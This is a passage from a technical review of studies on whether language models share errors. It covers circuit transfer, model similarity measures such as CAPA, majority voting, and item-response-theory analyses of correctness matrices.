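A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model with everything disabled. If one circuit handled both the bag and the advert break problems, a fault in it could cause the same error on both.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits carry over between versions of much simpler tasks. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. Another is to say which item is in a given box after reading a list of boxes and their contents. The researchers varied the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter, found a circuit for each version, and tried it on another version of the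 same task. They did this for 136 pairs of versions across GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B:

| Task | Both circuits carry over | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding the item in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

At least one circuit carried over in 95% of the pairs, but both did in only 32%. When only one carries over, it may contain everything the other version needs and more, or the two versions may use different mechanisms that partly overlap.

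The seven pairs in which neither circuit carried over are the best evidence that a model handles two versions of a task differently. They include recipient pairs in all three models and box pairs in Llama and Qwen. In Llama's box pair, one version asked about the first item in the list and the other about the eighth, which a person would hardly call different tasks. Addition and sequence completion had no such pairs, but the addition result comes from five pairs in one model.

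A circuit that works on two kinds of problem can still contain separate mechanisms for them. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit using a mixture of addition and box questions, and it had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit they found using addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one they found using boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition.

The researchers used only tasks that each model does reasonably well, so these circuits mostly explain right answers. For errors, they cite an earlier study of how models close brackets in code. It found several competing mechanisms and traced errors to cases where faulty ones outweigh sound ones. If knapsack problems work the same way, a model could have a mechanism for dynamic programming and still pack greedily. It would repeat the error on the adverts only if the greedy mechanism outweighed the sound one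 there too.

### Renamed and rewritten problems

The PutnamGAP study found different patterns of failure after renaming and after deeper rewriting, which makes it sometimes relevant to this question. But Hao and colleagues measured these patterns in the models' written solutions, and they state that their names for the patterns are not claims about internal state.

Hao and colleagues compared the words in each attempt with those in an earlier solution. After a renaming, failed attempts resembled the model's own correct solution to the original problem less than successful attempts did, by 0.75 standard deviations on average. The gap was only 0.23 when they compared attempts with an expert's solution instead. After a rewrite, the gap from the expert's solution was 0.35. They call the renaming pattern "self-inconsistency" and the rewriting pattern "strategy drift". Some of the gap is expected,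 because a wrong solution has to differ from a right one somewhere.

They also gave four models the opening of the expert's solution, up to the first equation. On renamed problems, 90 attempts succeeded only with this help and 28 only without it. The help had no significant effect on rewritten problems. Giving a model the opening of its own earlier solution did not help significantly on renamed problems.

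Each of these failures follows an earlier success, so none is a repeated mistake. But they show that changing only the names in a problem can change how a model works through it.

### A small set of habitual methods

Models use fewer methods than people do, as the comparison by Jangra and Muresan suggested. In *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?*, Lee, Chon and colleagues (2025) used a language model to group correct programs for the same problem by algorithm. On easy problems from the contest site AtCoder, 25 correct programs written by people used about three different algorithms, while 25 written by a model used about two.

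The researchers also calculated an effective number of algorithms,

exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of programs that use algorithm *i*. Two equally common algorithms give 2, while a split of 95% to 5% gives 1.22. On the easy AtCoder problems, human programs averaged 2.08, those by DeepSeek Coder 33B averaged 1.55, and those by GPT-4o averaged 1.22. GPT-4o solved more of these problems than any other model tested, and its solutions were the least varied.

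The grouping is only approximate. Human reviewers accepted 72% of the decisions on the program pairs whose text differed most, and they agreed only weakly with one another (kappa of 0.25). The study also compares one model with many people, and a single programmer might have equally narrow habits. Jangra and Muresan partly answer this objection by pooling the programs of 24 models. The pool was still less varied than the output of one model with suitable prompting, and that model's output reached only about 70% of human diversity.

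Prompting helps, so models can evidently produce more methods than they normally do. The evidence from mathematics is similar. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that, even with repeated attempts, four models with strong final answers found fewer distinct valid strategies than a human reference set contains.

These counts include only correct or valid solutions. Failed attempts could be more varied, because a problem usually has few suitable methods and many unsuitable ones. Which algorithm a model uses may also depend on the story in which the problem is set. According to Jangra and Muresan, Narula and colleagues found on 11 programming tasks that irrelevant details, such as team names and colour themes, could substantially change which algorithms models used. A model might therefore use different methods for the bag and the adverts just because one is about hiking and the other about radio.

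A matching error reveals less about whether two problems are similar when the model makes most of its errors with the same few methods. Suppose that, on any problem, 80% of a model's wrong-method errors are greedy and four other methods account for 5% each. Two such errors on unrelated problems will then use the same method 65% of the time (0.8² + 4 × 0.05²). Even if errors on similar problems always matched, matches would be only about 1.5 times as common as on unrelated problems. If the model used all five methods equally often, errors on unrelated problems would match 20% of the time, so matches could be up to five times as common on similar problems.

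## How often different models give the same wrong answer

Companies train their models on similar kinds of text, so different models may well pick up the same habits, and their errors suggest that they do. When two models both miss a multiple-choice question, they pick the same wrong option roughly two to three times as often as they would by guessing randomly. Programs written by different models also often fail on the same inputs. Errors are therefore systematic, and many models share some wrong answers. But nearly all of this evidence comes from comparing different models on the same problem, so it can't show that two problems are alike.

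### Agreement across hundreds of models

The largest measurement comes from Kim and colleagues, who used published answers from two leaderboards. Hugging Face's covers open models, including many adaptations of other models, and most of its questions have ten options. Stanford's HELM covers both open and proprietary models, and its questions have four. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both had missed and counted how often the wrong answers matched. They compared the result with the 1/(*k* − 1) baseline for random guessing:

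| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Same answer if both guess | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs of models above the guessing rate | 100% | 97.5% |

They then estimated how much each shared feature adds to the agreement, in percentage points:

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
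| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both one standard deviation above average accuracy | +5.0 | +13.6 |

Models of similar size also agreed more. But two models of average accuracy from different developers, and with different architectures where these were known, still gave the same wrong answer to about 40% of the questions they both missed on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM. Most of the agreement therefore doesn't depend on a shared developer or a known shared architecture.

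Some pairs agree much more often than that. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. These shared mistakes hint at a hidden similarity between the models rather than between the problems.

In a third dataset, which has no answer options, twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated some of the same pairs by hand. The models' deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, even between models from different companies. This figure overstates how much error the models share, because the same human rating is subtracted from both models' ratings. If two models and the human rater all made unrelated errors of equal size, the correlation would still be 0.5.

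Shared errors matter when one model grades another, because the grader will accept a wrong answer that it would also have given. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer.

### Tempting options and faulty answer keys

Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong options. An early study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, removed the passages from nine reading questions with three options each and asked GPT-4o each question 1,200 times, with the options in random order. On three of the nine questions, the model chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. When given only the options, without the question, it still strongly favoured one, though not always the same one as before.

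The same study compared 37 models on a test of about 12,000 questions. Every pair matched on wrong answers more often than guessing would produce, and the median pair was 13 standard deviations above the guessing rate. That would correspond to a match rate of roughly 19%, against about 13% for guessing. Even this modest excess is very unlikely to be luck, because the two models in the median pair both missed about 4,600 questions. Kim and colleagues found much more agreement on questions of the same kind, so the level of agreement must depend on which models one compares, and perhaps on how one collects their answers.

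Most near-unanimous errors came from faults in the test. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same option that was marked wrong, but in six of them the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right. The answer that Claude Haiku 4.5 kept giving to the flower-bed problem was similarly defensible.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Counting how often two models choose the same option, right or wrong, makes accurate models look alike. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models and grouped them by this kind of agreement. They grouped Claude Opus 4.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and concluded that similarity follows ability more than developer.

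Differences in accuracy alone could produce that grouping. Opus scored 86.9%, Gemini 90.5% and Sonnet 80.3%. If their errors were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options, Opus would agree with Gemini on 79% of the questions and with Sonnet on 71%, because Gemini is right more often.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

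CAPA = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ).

Here *c*ₒ is the observed agreement and *c*ₑ is the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. If the models are right with average probabilities *a*₁ and *a*₂, and every question has *k* options, then

*c*ₑ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*k* − 1).

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both choose the same wrong option. If Opus agreed with each of the other two models on 80% of the questions, its CAPA would be about 0.05 with Gemini, hardly more than chance, and about 0.32 with Sonnet.

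CAPA calculates observed agreement from the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. It therefore treats two models as nearly identical if one is split 51 to 49 between two options and the other 49 to 51, even though their top choices differ. CAPA also distinguishes between different wrong answers. An older measure, error consistency, records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it would give a perfect score to two models that were always wrong in different ways.

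Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models were more similar to each other, which is consistent with what Kim and colleagues found.

This does not necessarily mean that stronger models reason more alike. CAPA assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options, so two models get a higher similarity score when they both choose the same tempting option. Stronger models also miss fewer easy questions, so hard and faulty questions make up a larger share of their errors. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty explains little of the trend. But Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others and that accurate models may choose those more often, which neither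 measure adjusts for.

### The chance that both models are wrong

Two models can only share a wrong answer if both are wrong, and how often that happens depends on their error rates and on the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the error rates and *r* is the correlation. The first term is the overlap that unrelated errors would produce. The second is the covariance of the two models' errors, which is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations.

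If two models had error rates of 20% and 30% and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 6% of the questions (0.2 × 0.3). A correlation of 0.3 between their errors would add 0.3 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 5.5 percentage points, so both would be wrong on about 11.5% of the questions, nearly twice as many. When both are wrong on a true-or-false question, they must give the same answer, but on a four-option question they may choose different wrong answers. If they matched on 60% of their shared errors, as the average pair on HELM does, they would give the same wrong answer to about 7% of all questions.

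Pairing models from different families reduces shared mistakes only a little. Gorbett and colleagues used two methods to estimate models' verdicts on true-or-false claims from their internal activity. With one method, the correlation between models was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. With the other, it was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them. In the example above, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the share of questions that both models miss from 12.6% to 10.8%.

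*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports an error correlation of 0.68 between repeated attempts by one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. Questions that are hard for every model also produce high correlations, so these figures don't necessarily reflect shared flaws.

### Voting and unanimous errors

If models made unrelated errors, a majority vote would remove most of them. The 15 models in the Colombian law test averaged 74.6% accuracy, so their majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors were unrelated. The vote was actually right 84.3% of the time, better than the average model but worse than the best one, which scored 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

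That 87% may be less striking than it looks. If it is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, then a question missed by only one model counts as 100%. When two failing models guess among three wrong options, the expected share is 67%. So the figure isn't comparable to a third, or to the 60% from HELM.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and they infer that the group "knows" the answer even though voting doesn't identify it. The gap between 98.4% and the vote's accuracy is little evidence for this, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

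Of the questions that almost every model missed, some depended on a document the models did not receive, some depended on court rulings too recent for their training data, and some had a right answer such as "none of the above". One had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". These failures came from features of the questions, and grouping questions by shared failures would put together questions from quite different areas of law.

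The format of a test also affects how often models converge. Liu had four models from different developers answer seven sets of questions and counted how often all four gave the same wrong answer:

| Test | Questions | Unanimous wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (contest maths) | 60 | 0% |
| MATH-500 (contest maths) | 500 | 0.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1,319 | 1.4% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 674 | 4.0% |
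| GPQA (graduate science, multiple choice) | 198 | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects, up to ten options) | 1,000 | 14.3% |

Liu concludes that models' blind spots are mostly individual in maths and partly shared in science. The table supports this only weakly, since olympiad maths has a higher rate than graduate science, and zero cases in 60 problems is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The high rate for MMLU-Pro is easier to explain, because multiple-choice questions have fewer possible wrong answers. The majority answer was right on only 46% of those questions, which is low for models this strong, so some of the unanimous errors may come from how Liu collected or graded the answers.

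Liu looked at the unanimous errors in science and found that the models had applied a common convention where it didn't fit, such as giving a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use. A convention like that could cause the same mistake on many related questions, but Liu did not test this.

### Wrong programs that behave alike

The equivalent test for programs is to run two wrong programs on the same inputs and compare their outputs. Unlike in multiple choice, nobody has written a tempting wrong answer in advance, and the number of possible outputs is usually huge, so two programs that print the same wrong results on many inputs are unlikely to have done so by luck.

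Researchers disagree about how often different models give the same wrong answer. *UCoder* (2025) assumes that correct programs produce identical outputs while incorrect ones fail in different ways, so the largest group of matching programs is probably right. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) found that choosing by consensus consistently failed because models often wrote similar incorrect programs, a problem it calls the "popularity trap". However, it compared the text of the programs as well as judging whether they worked.

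*Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest problem on which a vote among GPT-4o's programs would choose a wrong one. The task is to replace the question marks in a string with letters so that the letters of a second string appear in it in order. About 7% of the programs were correct, while 23% shared a single wrong behaviour. In the paper's example of this behaviour, the program never moves on to the next letter of the second string. Because all the programs came from one model, this result doesn't show whether different models would make the same mistake.

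On easier tasks, agreement between models is a much better sign of correctness. Liu ran programs written by different models on the same inputs and grouped them by their outputs. When all the programs matched, 95.2% passed separate tests, compared with 52.9% when they did not. All the models' programs were therefore sometimes wrong in the same way on these tasks, but this was uncommon.

Nogueira and colleagues made a broader comparison of 12 models on 224 problems, but they recorded only which tests each program failed, not what it printed. Among programs that had passed a few basic tests, 65.9% of pairs failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would predict. The average pair scored 2.04 on their measure of excess overlap. The maximum score is 3 with ten ordinary tests per problem, so this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68. Overlap was even stronger on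 edge cases. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised reliability only from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that would have been possible if failures were unrelated.

In this study, stronger models failed in less similar ways, the reverse of the trend in multiple-choice tests. One reason may be that weaker models share simple faults that stronger ones avoid. On one problem, for example, 254 programs ran out of time because they used a slow method. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models wrote none.

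Programs with the same mistake can also fail different tests. On a problem about connecting values in a grid, 34 faulty programs produced 16 different patterns of failed tests, yet most of them used totals such as the grid's dimensions and ignored how the values were arranged. Counting identical failures would have missed most of this agreement.

Some kinds of failure vary more from model to model. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) examined 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed, written by seven models, and found that the types of error differed strongly between models and between programming languages. Such programs often print no output to compare.

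### From one problem to two

Two of the programming studies compare related tasks, so they come closer to showing whether a mistake carries over from one problem to another.

Dai and colleagues studied when agreement between two programs is good evidence that they are correct. They first compared programs written from an English problem statement with programs written from its Chinese translation. Agreement between these barely raised the chance that a program was correct, as we would expect if the same errors occurred in both languages. They then had models solve an inverse problem, which asks for the inputs that produce a given output and often needs a different algorithm. For example, the inverse of writing data in a format is reading it back. With GPT-4o on 175 problems, a program consistent with a solution to the inverse was 14 to 17 percentage points more likely to be correct than one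 that passed the best competing check.

This fits the idea that errors recur when the algorithm stays the same but not when it changes. But a translation keeps the story as well as the algorithm, so either could explain why the errors persist. The comparison also measures how often matching programs are correct, so it doesn't show how often wrong programs match. Some of the gain may come from easy problems, since a problem is probably easy for a model that can solve both it and its inverse.

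In the other case, Ron and colleagues had coding agents write 48 versions of a missile-launch program. At least two versions failed together on 429 of the million inputs. If the versions had failed independently, this would have happened on about 115. Most of the faulty versions went wrong on two of the 15 launch conditions, numbers 9 and 14. Each condition is either true or false, so two programs that get the same one wrong give the same wrong value for it.

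Both conditions ask whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size. The right method finds the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that encloses them. The same wrong method appears in two related tasks, in programs by several agents and in all three programming languages. However, the faulty program that Ron and colleagues print uses one function for this calculation, which both conditions can call, so the agent that wrote it may have made the mistake only once. Asking a model to write a separate program for each condition would show whether it repeats the mistake.

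## Which questions are missed by the same models

Researchers can look for related questions by recording only which models got each question wrong, without considering what the wrong answers were. If the same models keep failing the bag problem and the advert problem, the two may depend on the same ability. This method does not require anyone to read the programs, and it works for any questions that many models have attempted. So far it has mostly detected overall skill, a preference for certain answer letters, and pairs of nearly identical models. No published evidence shows that it can find problems that share an algorithm.

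### Correlating the columns

For any two questions in a correctness matrix, let *a* be the number of models that fail both, *d* the number that solve both, and *b* and *c* the numbers that fail only one or only the other. The correlation between the two columns is

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*)).

In the invented matrix of six models, three models fail both the bag and advert problems and the other three solve both, so φ is 1. For the bag and shortest-route problems, φ is (1 × 1 − 2 × 2)/9, or −0.33. Six models are far too few to draw any conclusion from, because if three models failed each problem at random, the same three would fail both problems one time in 20.

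With more models, a researcher could correlate every pair of columns and look for groups of questions that correlate strongly with each other and weakly with the rest. Each group might correspond to an algorithm, even one that nobody had named in advance.

### Overall skill makes unrelated questions correlate

Suppose half of the models answer any question correctly 90% of the time, and the other half 30% of the time. Take two questions that have nothing in common, so that each model's result on one is independent of its result on the other. Across all the models, each question has a 40% failure rate, so we might expect both to be wrong 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of the time. The actual figure is (0.1² + 0.7²)/2, or 25%, because the weaker models account for nearly all of the double failures. The correlation is therefore

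(0.25 − 0.16) / (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.375.

The correlation of 0.375 would not be evidence of a link between the two questions, because every other pair of questions would have the same correlation, and it would disappear if we looked only at the strong models or only at the weak ones. It could still be mistaken for strong evidence, because a correlation across 100 models has a standard error of about 0.1.

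Real scores show the same effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) compares models' scores on the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64. After removing the part of each score that the model's size predicts, the average fell to 0.48, and some correlations became slightly negative. Size is only a rough guide to skill, so much of the remaining 0.48 may be due to skill as well.

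### How item response theory removes skill

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for tests taken by people, estimates skill from the answers themselves. In a common version, each model has a skill θ, and each question has a difficulty *b* and a slope *a*. The chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

The steeper a question's slope, the more sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If a question has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, a model with a skill of 2.2 solves it 90% of the time, and one with a skill of −0.85 solves it 30% of the time. For multiple-choice questions, a third number can set a minimum chance of success, such as 25% with four options, to allow for guessing.

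The theory assumes that only skill links a model's answers to different questions. To check this, researchers score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then subtract the predicted chance of success to get a residual. If a model has a 90% chance of solving both the bag and the adverts but fails both, both residuals are −0.9. When many models unexpectedly fail both questions or unexpectedly solve both, the residuals correlate, and overall skill can't explain the correlation.

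*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured how residuals correlate between pairs of questions in five question sets, using between 3,467 and 4,680 models for each set. The average correlation was close to zero in every set. The correlation exceeded 0.20 for 2.1% of pairs in a test of truthfulness, about 1% in three other sets, and 0.2% in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Li and colleagues think shared templates or topics probably explain these exceptions, but they do not report which pairs were involved.

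These percentages would be small even if the questions grouped perfectly by algorithm. AlgoSimBench uses 231 algorithm labels, and if they were equally common, only about 0.4% of pairs would share one. Testing for such groups requires knowing whether correlated pairs share a technique more often than other pairs do, and the averages can't show that.

Li and colleagues first removed questions whose results barely correlated with the models' total scores, which may have excluded some that depended on a special technique. Many models on public leaderboards are adaptations of the same few originals, so a quirk of one original can appear in hundreds of rows and make two questions correlate, even though it is a single observation.

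### Testing for groups instead of pairs

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested the idea that questions which need the same missing knowledge should be right or wrong together. A single correlation is noisy, so the test combines many of them by calculating the eigenvalues of the whole correlation matrix. An eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in the results follows one shared pattern. If *n* questions all have a correlation of κ with each other and none with the rest, the group produces an eigenvalue of

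1 + (*n* − 1)κ.

With a correlation of 0.1, a group of nine questions gives 1.8, while a group of 173 gives 18.2.

If all the questions were unrelated and the data were unlimited, every eigenvalue would be 1. With limited data, chance alone spreads them out, up to a limit of about

(1 + √γ)²,

where γ is the number of questions divided by the number of rows in the matrix. For 173 questions and 100 rows, the limit is 5.36. An eigenvalue above it suggests that some questions really do succeed and fail together.

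Ali first applied the test to repeated attempts by one model. Each row was one pass through all the questions, and the analysis kept only questions that the model answered correctly in 5% to 95% of passes. The model is the same on every pass, so only something in the testing procedure, not missing knowledge, could make it miss two questions on the same passes.

In 12 runs, every answer had its own random seed, the number that determines the random choices a model makes while writing. None of these runs had an eigenvalue above the limit. In three other runs, all the questions in a pass shared either a seed or a set of worked examples, and all three exceeded it. Here are those three and two of the independent runs:

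| Run | Largest eigenvalue | Limit expected from chance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, independent seeds | 2.56 | 2.74 |
| Llama-3-8B, independent seeds | 4.97 | 5.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shared seed | 10.00 | 2.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shared examples | 4.77 | 3.86 |
| Llama-3-8B, shared examples | 11.31 | 6.89 |

A shared seed gives every question the same random numbers. If these favour the letter B, the model does better on all the questions whose answer is B and worse on the others. With shared examples, Llama-3-8B tended to copy the letters of the example answers. In both cases, the correlations would have made groups of questions look related when they had only an answer letter in common.

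The independent runs also show why repeated runs of one model don't help find similar problems. A model's habits affect how often it fails each problem, but not which runs it fails on. Habits can therefore produce correlations between problems only when researchers compare models with different habits.

### Twenty-four models and the letter A

Ali next gave 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, to 24 models. Their accuracy ranged from 35.0% to 72.8%, so differences in overall skill were bound to produce a large eigenvalue. Ali therefore compared the results with those of models simulated using item response theory, which differed only in skill.

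Simulation is necessary because a single skill can also produce a second large eigenvalue. Results are only right or wrong, so two questions of similar difficulty correlate more strongly than an easy question and a hard one. A researcher could mistake this pattern for a second skill.

The largest pattern was skill. The next had an eigenvalue of 49.9, more than simulations with a single skill would plausibly produce. It followed the letter of the correct answer, although it had looked like a group of questions needing the same knowledge. Ali tested this by reordering the options so that each correct answer appeared under all four letters in turn. A question's place in the pattern had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.64 with that of other questions whose answer had the same letter, and at most 0.16 with its own place before the reordering.

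One small model, Llama-3.2-1B, was largely responsible for the high eigenvalue. It answered A in 81% of its replies, so it did well on questions whose answer was A and worse than guessing on the others. Without it, the eigenvalue fell from 49.9 to 35.0, a value that a single skill could explain, although weaker patterns remained.

Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right with the correct answer in each of the four positions. A model that guesses with a fixed preference among the letters has at most a 1 in 256 chance of succeeding, which it reaches by guessing each letter equally often. Under this rule, a small excess over the single-skill simulations remained. Two versions of the simulation gave p-values of 0.026 and 0.041, close to the usual 0.05 threshold.

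The excess seems to come from a few closely related models. It disappeared whenever Ali kept only one model from each group of close relatives, but persisted when five other models were removed at random. The pairs that mattered most were Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. Removing only Llama-3.2-1B also took the result past the threshold, as did dropping the 217 questions on which at least one model's reply was unreadable.

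### Groups too small to detect

Models may still share weaknesses on related questions despite these results, because the test can miss small groups. Ali added artificial groups of linked questions to simulated data from a single model to see how often the test would find them. The test detected a weak link among all 173 questions every time. It detected a link four times as strong among only nine questions in 11% or 12% of simulations, hardly more than its 8.3% false-alarm rate.

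The difference arises because a group's eigenvalue depends on its size as well as on the correlation between its questions. In theory, a group can be detected only when its true eigenvalue exceeds about 1 + √γ, where γ is the number of questions divided by the number of rows. For 173 questions and 100 rows, that threshold is 2.3. A correlation of less than 0.01 is enough for all 173 questions to reach it, but a group of nine needs about 0.16. The strongest link in the simulations gave the nine questions a correlation of only about 0.1.

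Groups based on algorithms would probably be smaller still, because AlgoSimBench has only about four problems per label. In a matrix like the one with 24 models and 391 questions, a group would need an eigenvalue of about 5 to stand out, but four problems can't produce one above 4, even if exactly the same models fail all of them. Comparing pairs of problems directly would reveal four identical columns, but not the weaker correlations that are realistic, because with 24 models each correlation has a standard error of about 0.2.

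Large groups of questions are easier to find. In a simulation with the 24 models, Ali made 125 science and maths questions depend equally on the general skill and a second one. The test detected the second skill more than 90% of the time, but only about a fifth of the time when that skill was half as strong.

Researchers have also found broad abilities by using whole tasks as the columns. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reduces a table of scores to eight factors, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. Averaging over many questions makes such patterns much clearer, but it requires the questions to be sorted into tasks beforehand, and it can't separate two algorithms tested within the same task.

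### Skills taken from the text of the questions

Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLEVAL*, worked at a finer level, with 3,811 models, 9,523 questions and 100 named skills. Their method, SkillEval, predicts how well models will do on new questions. It might therefore seem to show that errors reveal which questions need the same skill. But the grouping comes from the questions, before the method uses any of the models' answers:

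1. GPT-4o-mini reads each question, along with the names of its benchmark and subtask, and lists the skills needed to answer it.
2. An embedding model compares the resulting 13,276 skill phrases, and a clustering program merges them into 100 skills.
3. A table records which skills each question needs.
4. A neural network uses the models' right and wrong answers to estimate how well each model has mastered each skill.

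For one model and one question, the predicted chance of success is

sigmoid(*f*(α(θ − *d*) ⊙ *q*)).

Here θ lists the model's mastery of the 100 skills, *d* lists the question's difficulty on each, and α is the question's slope. The list *q* has a 1 for each skill the question needs and a 0 for the rest, so the multiplication ⊙ removes the rest. The function *f* combines what is left, and the sigmoid turns the result into a probability. The answers determine θ but can't change *q*, so if GPT-4o-mini put the bag and the adverts under different skills, they would stay there however many models failed both.

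Three human annotators judged 780 pairings of a question with a skill and accepted 83.6% of them by majority vote. But some groups include questions that don't need the skill the group is named after. For example, one of the 451 questions in the "Quadratic Formula" group asks for the greatest value of (*a* + *b*)/*a* when *a* lies between −6 and −2 and *b* between 3 and 5. Solving it only requires choosing *a* = −6 and *b* = 3, which gives 0.5.

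### Why good predictions don't show that errors reveal skills

SkillEval's predicted scores on whole benchmarks correlated with the actual scores at 0.989. But a method can predict this well from how strong each model is and how hard the questions are, without any information about which questions belong together.

In a test on 200 new models, each model's own answers added little to predictions for single questions. Arda and colleagues measured how often the method gave a higher chance of success to a question that a model got right than to one it got wrong. It did so 68.2% of the time when it used the same average profile for every new model, and 69.3% of the time when it was given 7,618 answers from each model. Nearly all of its success at this task therefore came from estimating how hard each question is for models in general.

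The number of skills also made little difference. With 50 to 500 skills, the corresponding figure for all models together stayed between 71.6% and 72.1%. If the exact grouping were important for prediction, we would expect a larger difference between 50 and 500 groups.

Arda and colleagues also checked whether the estimated mastery of a skill predicted accuracy on new questions that needed it, after removing what broader scores already explained. As a comparison, they shuffled the skills among the new questions within each benchmark:

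| Scores already taken into account | Correlation with the real skills | With shuffled skills |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the five benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of the 38 subtasks | 0.021 | not reported |

The skills a question requires give some information about which models will miss it beyond their overall and benchmark accuracy, but almost none once their accuracy on the subtasks is known. Questions in one subtask often share a format as well as a skill, so either could explain why the same models miss them. The GSM-Symbolic templates have the same problem, since the story and the arithmetic could both explain repeated failures. Evidence that a skill matters would be stronger if the same models missed questions requiring it in different subtasks.

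### Learning the groups from the answers

The alternative is to let a program find its own dimensions of ability instead of using named skills. Arda and colleagues trained one such method, IRTNet, several times and compared the results. The same dimensions can come out in a different order or at a different angle, like two maps of a town with north in different places. They therefore rotated each result to match the others as closely as possible. If the data determined a single set of abilities, the dimensions should then have agreed:

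| Method | Correlation between runs after alignment |
|---|---|
| IRTNet, 232 dimensions | 0.43 |
| IRTNet, 512 dimensions | 0.17 |
| IRTNet, 1,024 dimensions | 0.10 |
| SkillEval, 100 named skills | 0.96 |

IRTNet predicted results on new questions slightly better than SkillEval did, despite this instability. So very different sets of dimensions can fit the same answers about equally well, and a researcher who reads one set as a list of skills might get a different list after retraining.

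Errors may still contain information about skills. Most of the hundreds of dimensions may be fitting noise, which could lower the average even if a few are stable. SkillEval's high figure doesn't prove that its skills are real, because every run uses the same table of questions and skills, and even a meaningless table might give stable estimates.

Rodriguez, Htut and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Examples in Multi-Dataset Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested whether item response models could detect a coarser grouping, the separate datasets that make up a benchmark. They found the models worse at detecting differences between the datasets than they had expected, and they too suggested adding information from the text of the questions.

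### Using the wrong option that a model chose

Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, kept a detail that a correctness matrix discards, namely which wrong option each model preferred. They did this for 189 models and 31,554 multiple-choice questions. They started from an extension of item response theory in which every option has its own slope *a* and basic appeal *c*. The chance that a model with skill θ chooses option *k* is

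exp(*a*ₖθ + *c*ₖ) / Σ exp(*a*ⱼθ + *c*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the options *j*. One wrong option may attract the weakest models, while another attracts models that know part of the answer. Fei and colleagues also allowed for each model's preference for certain positions, its confidence and its guessing habits.

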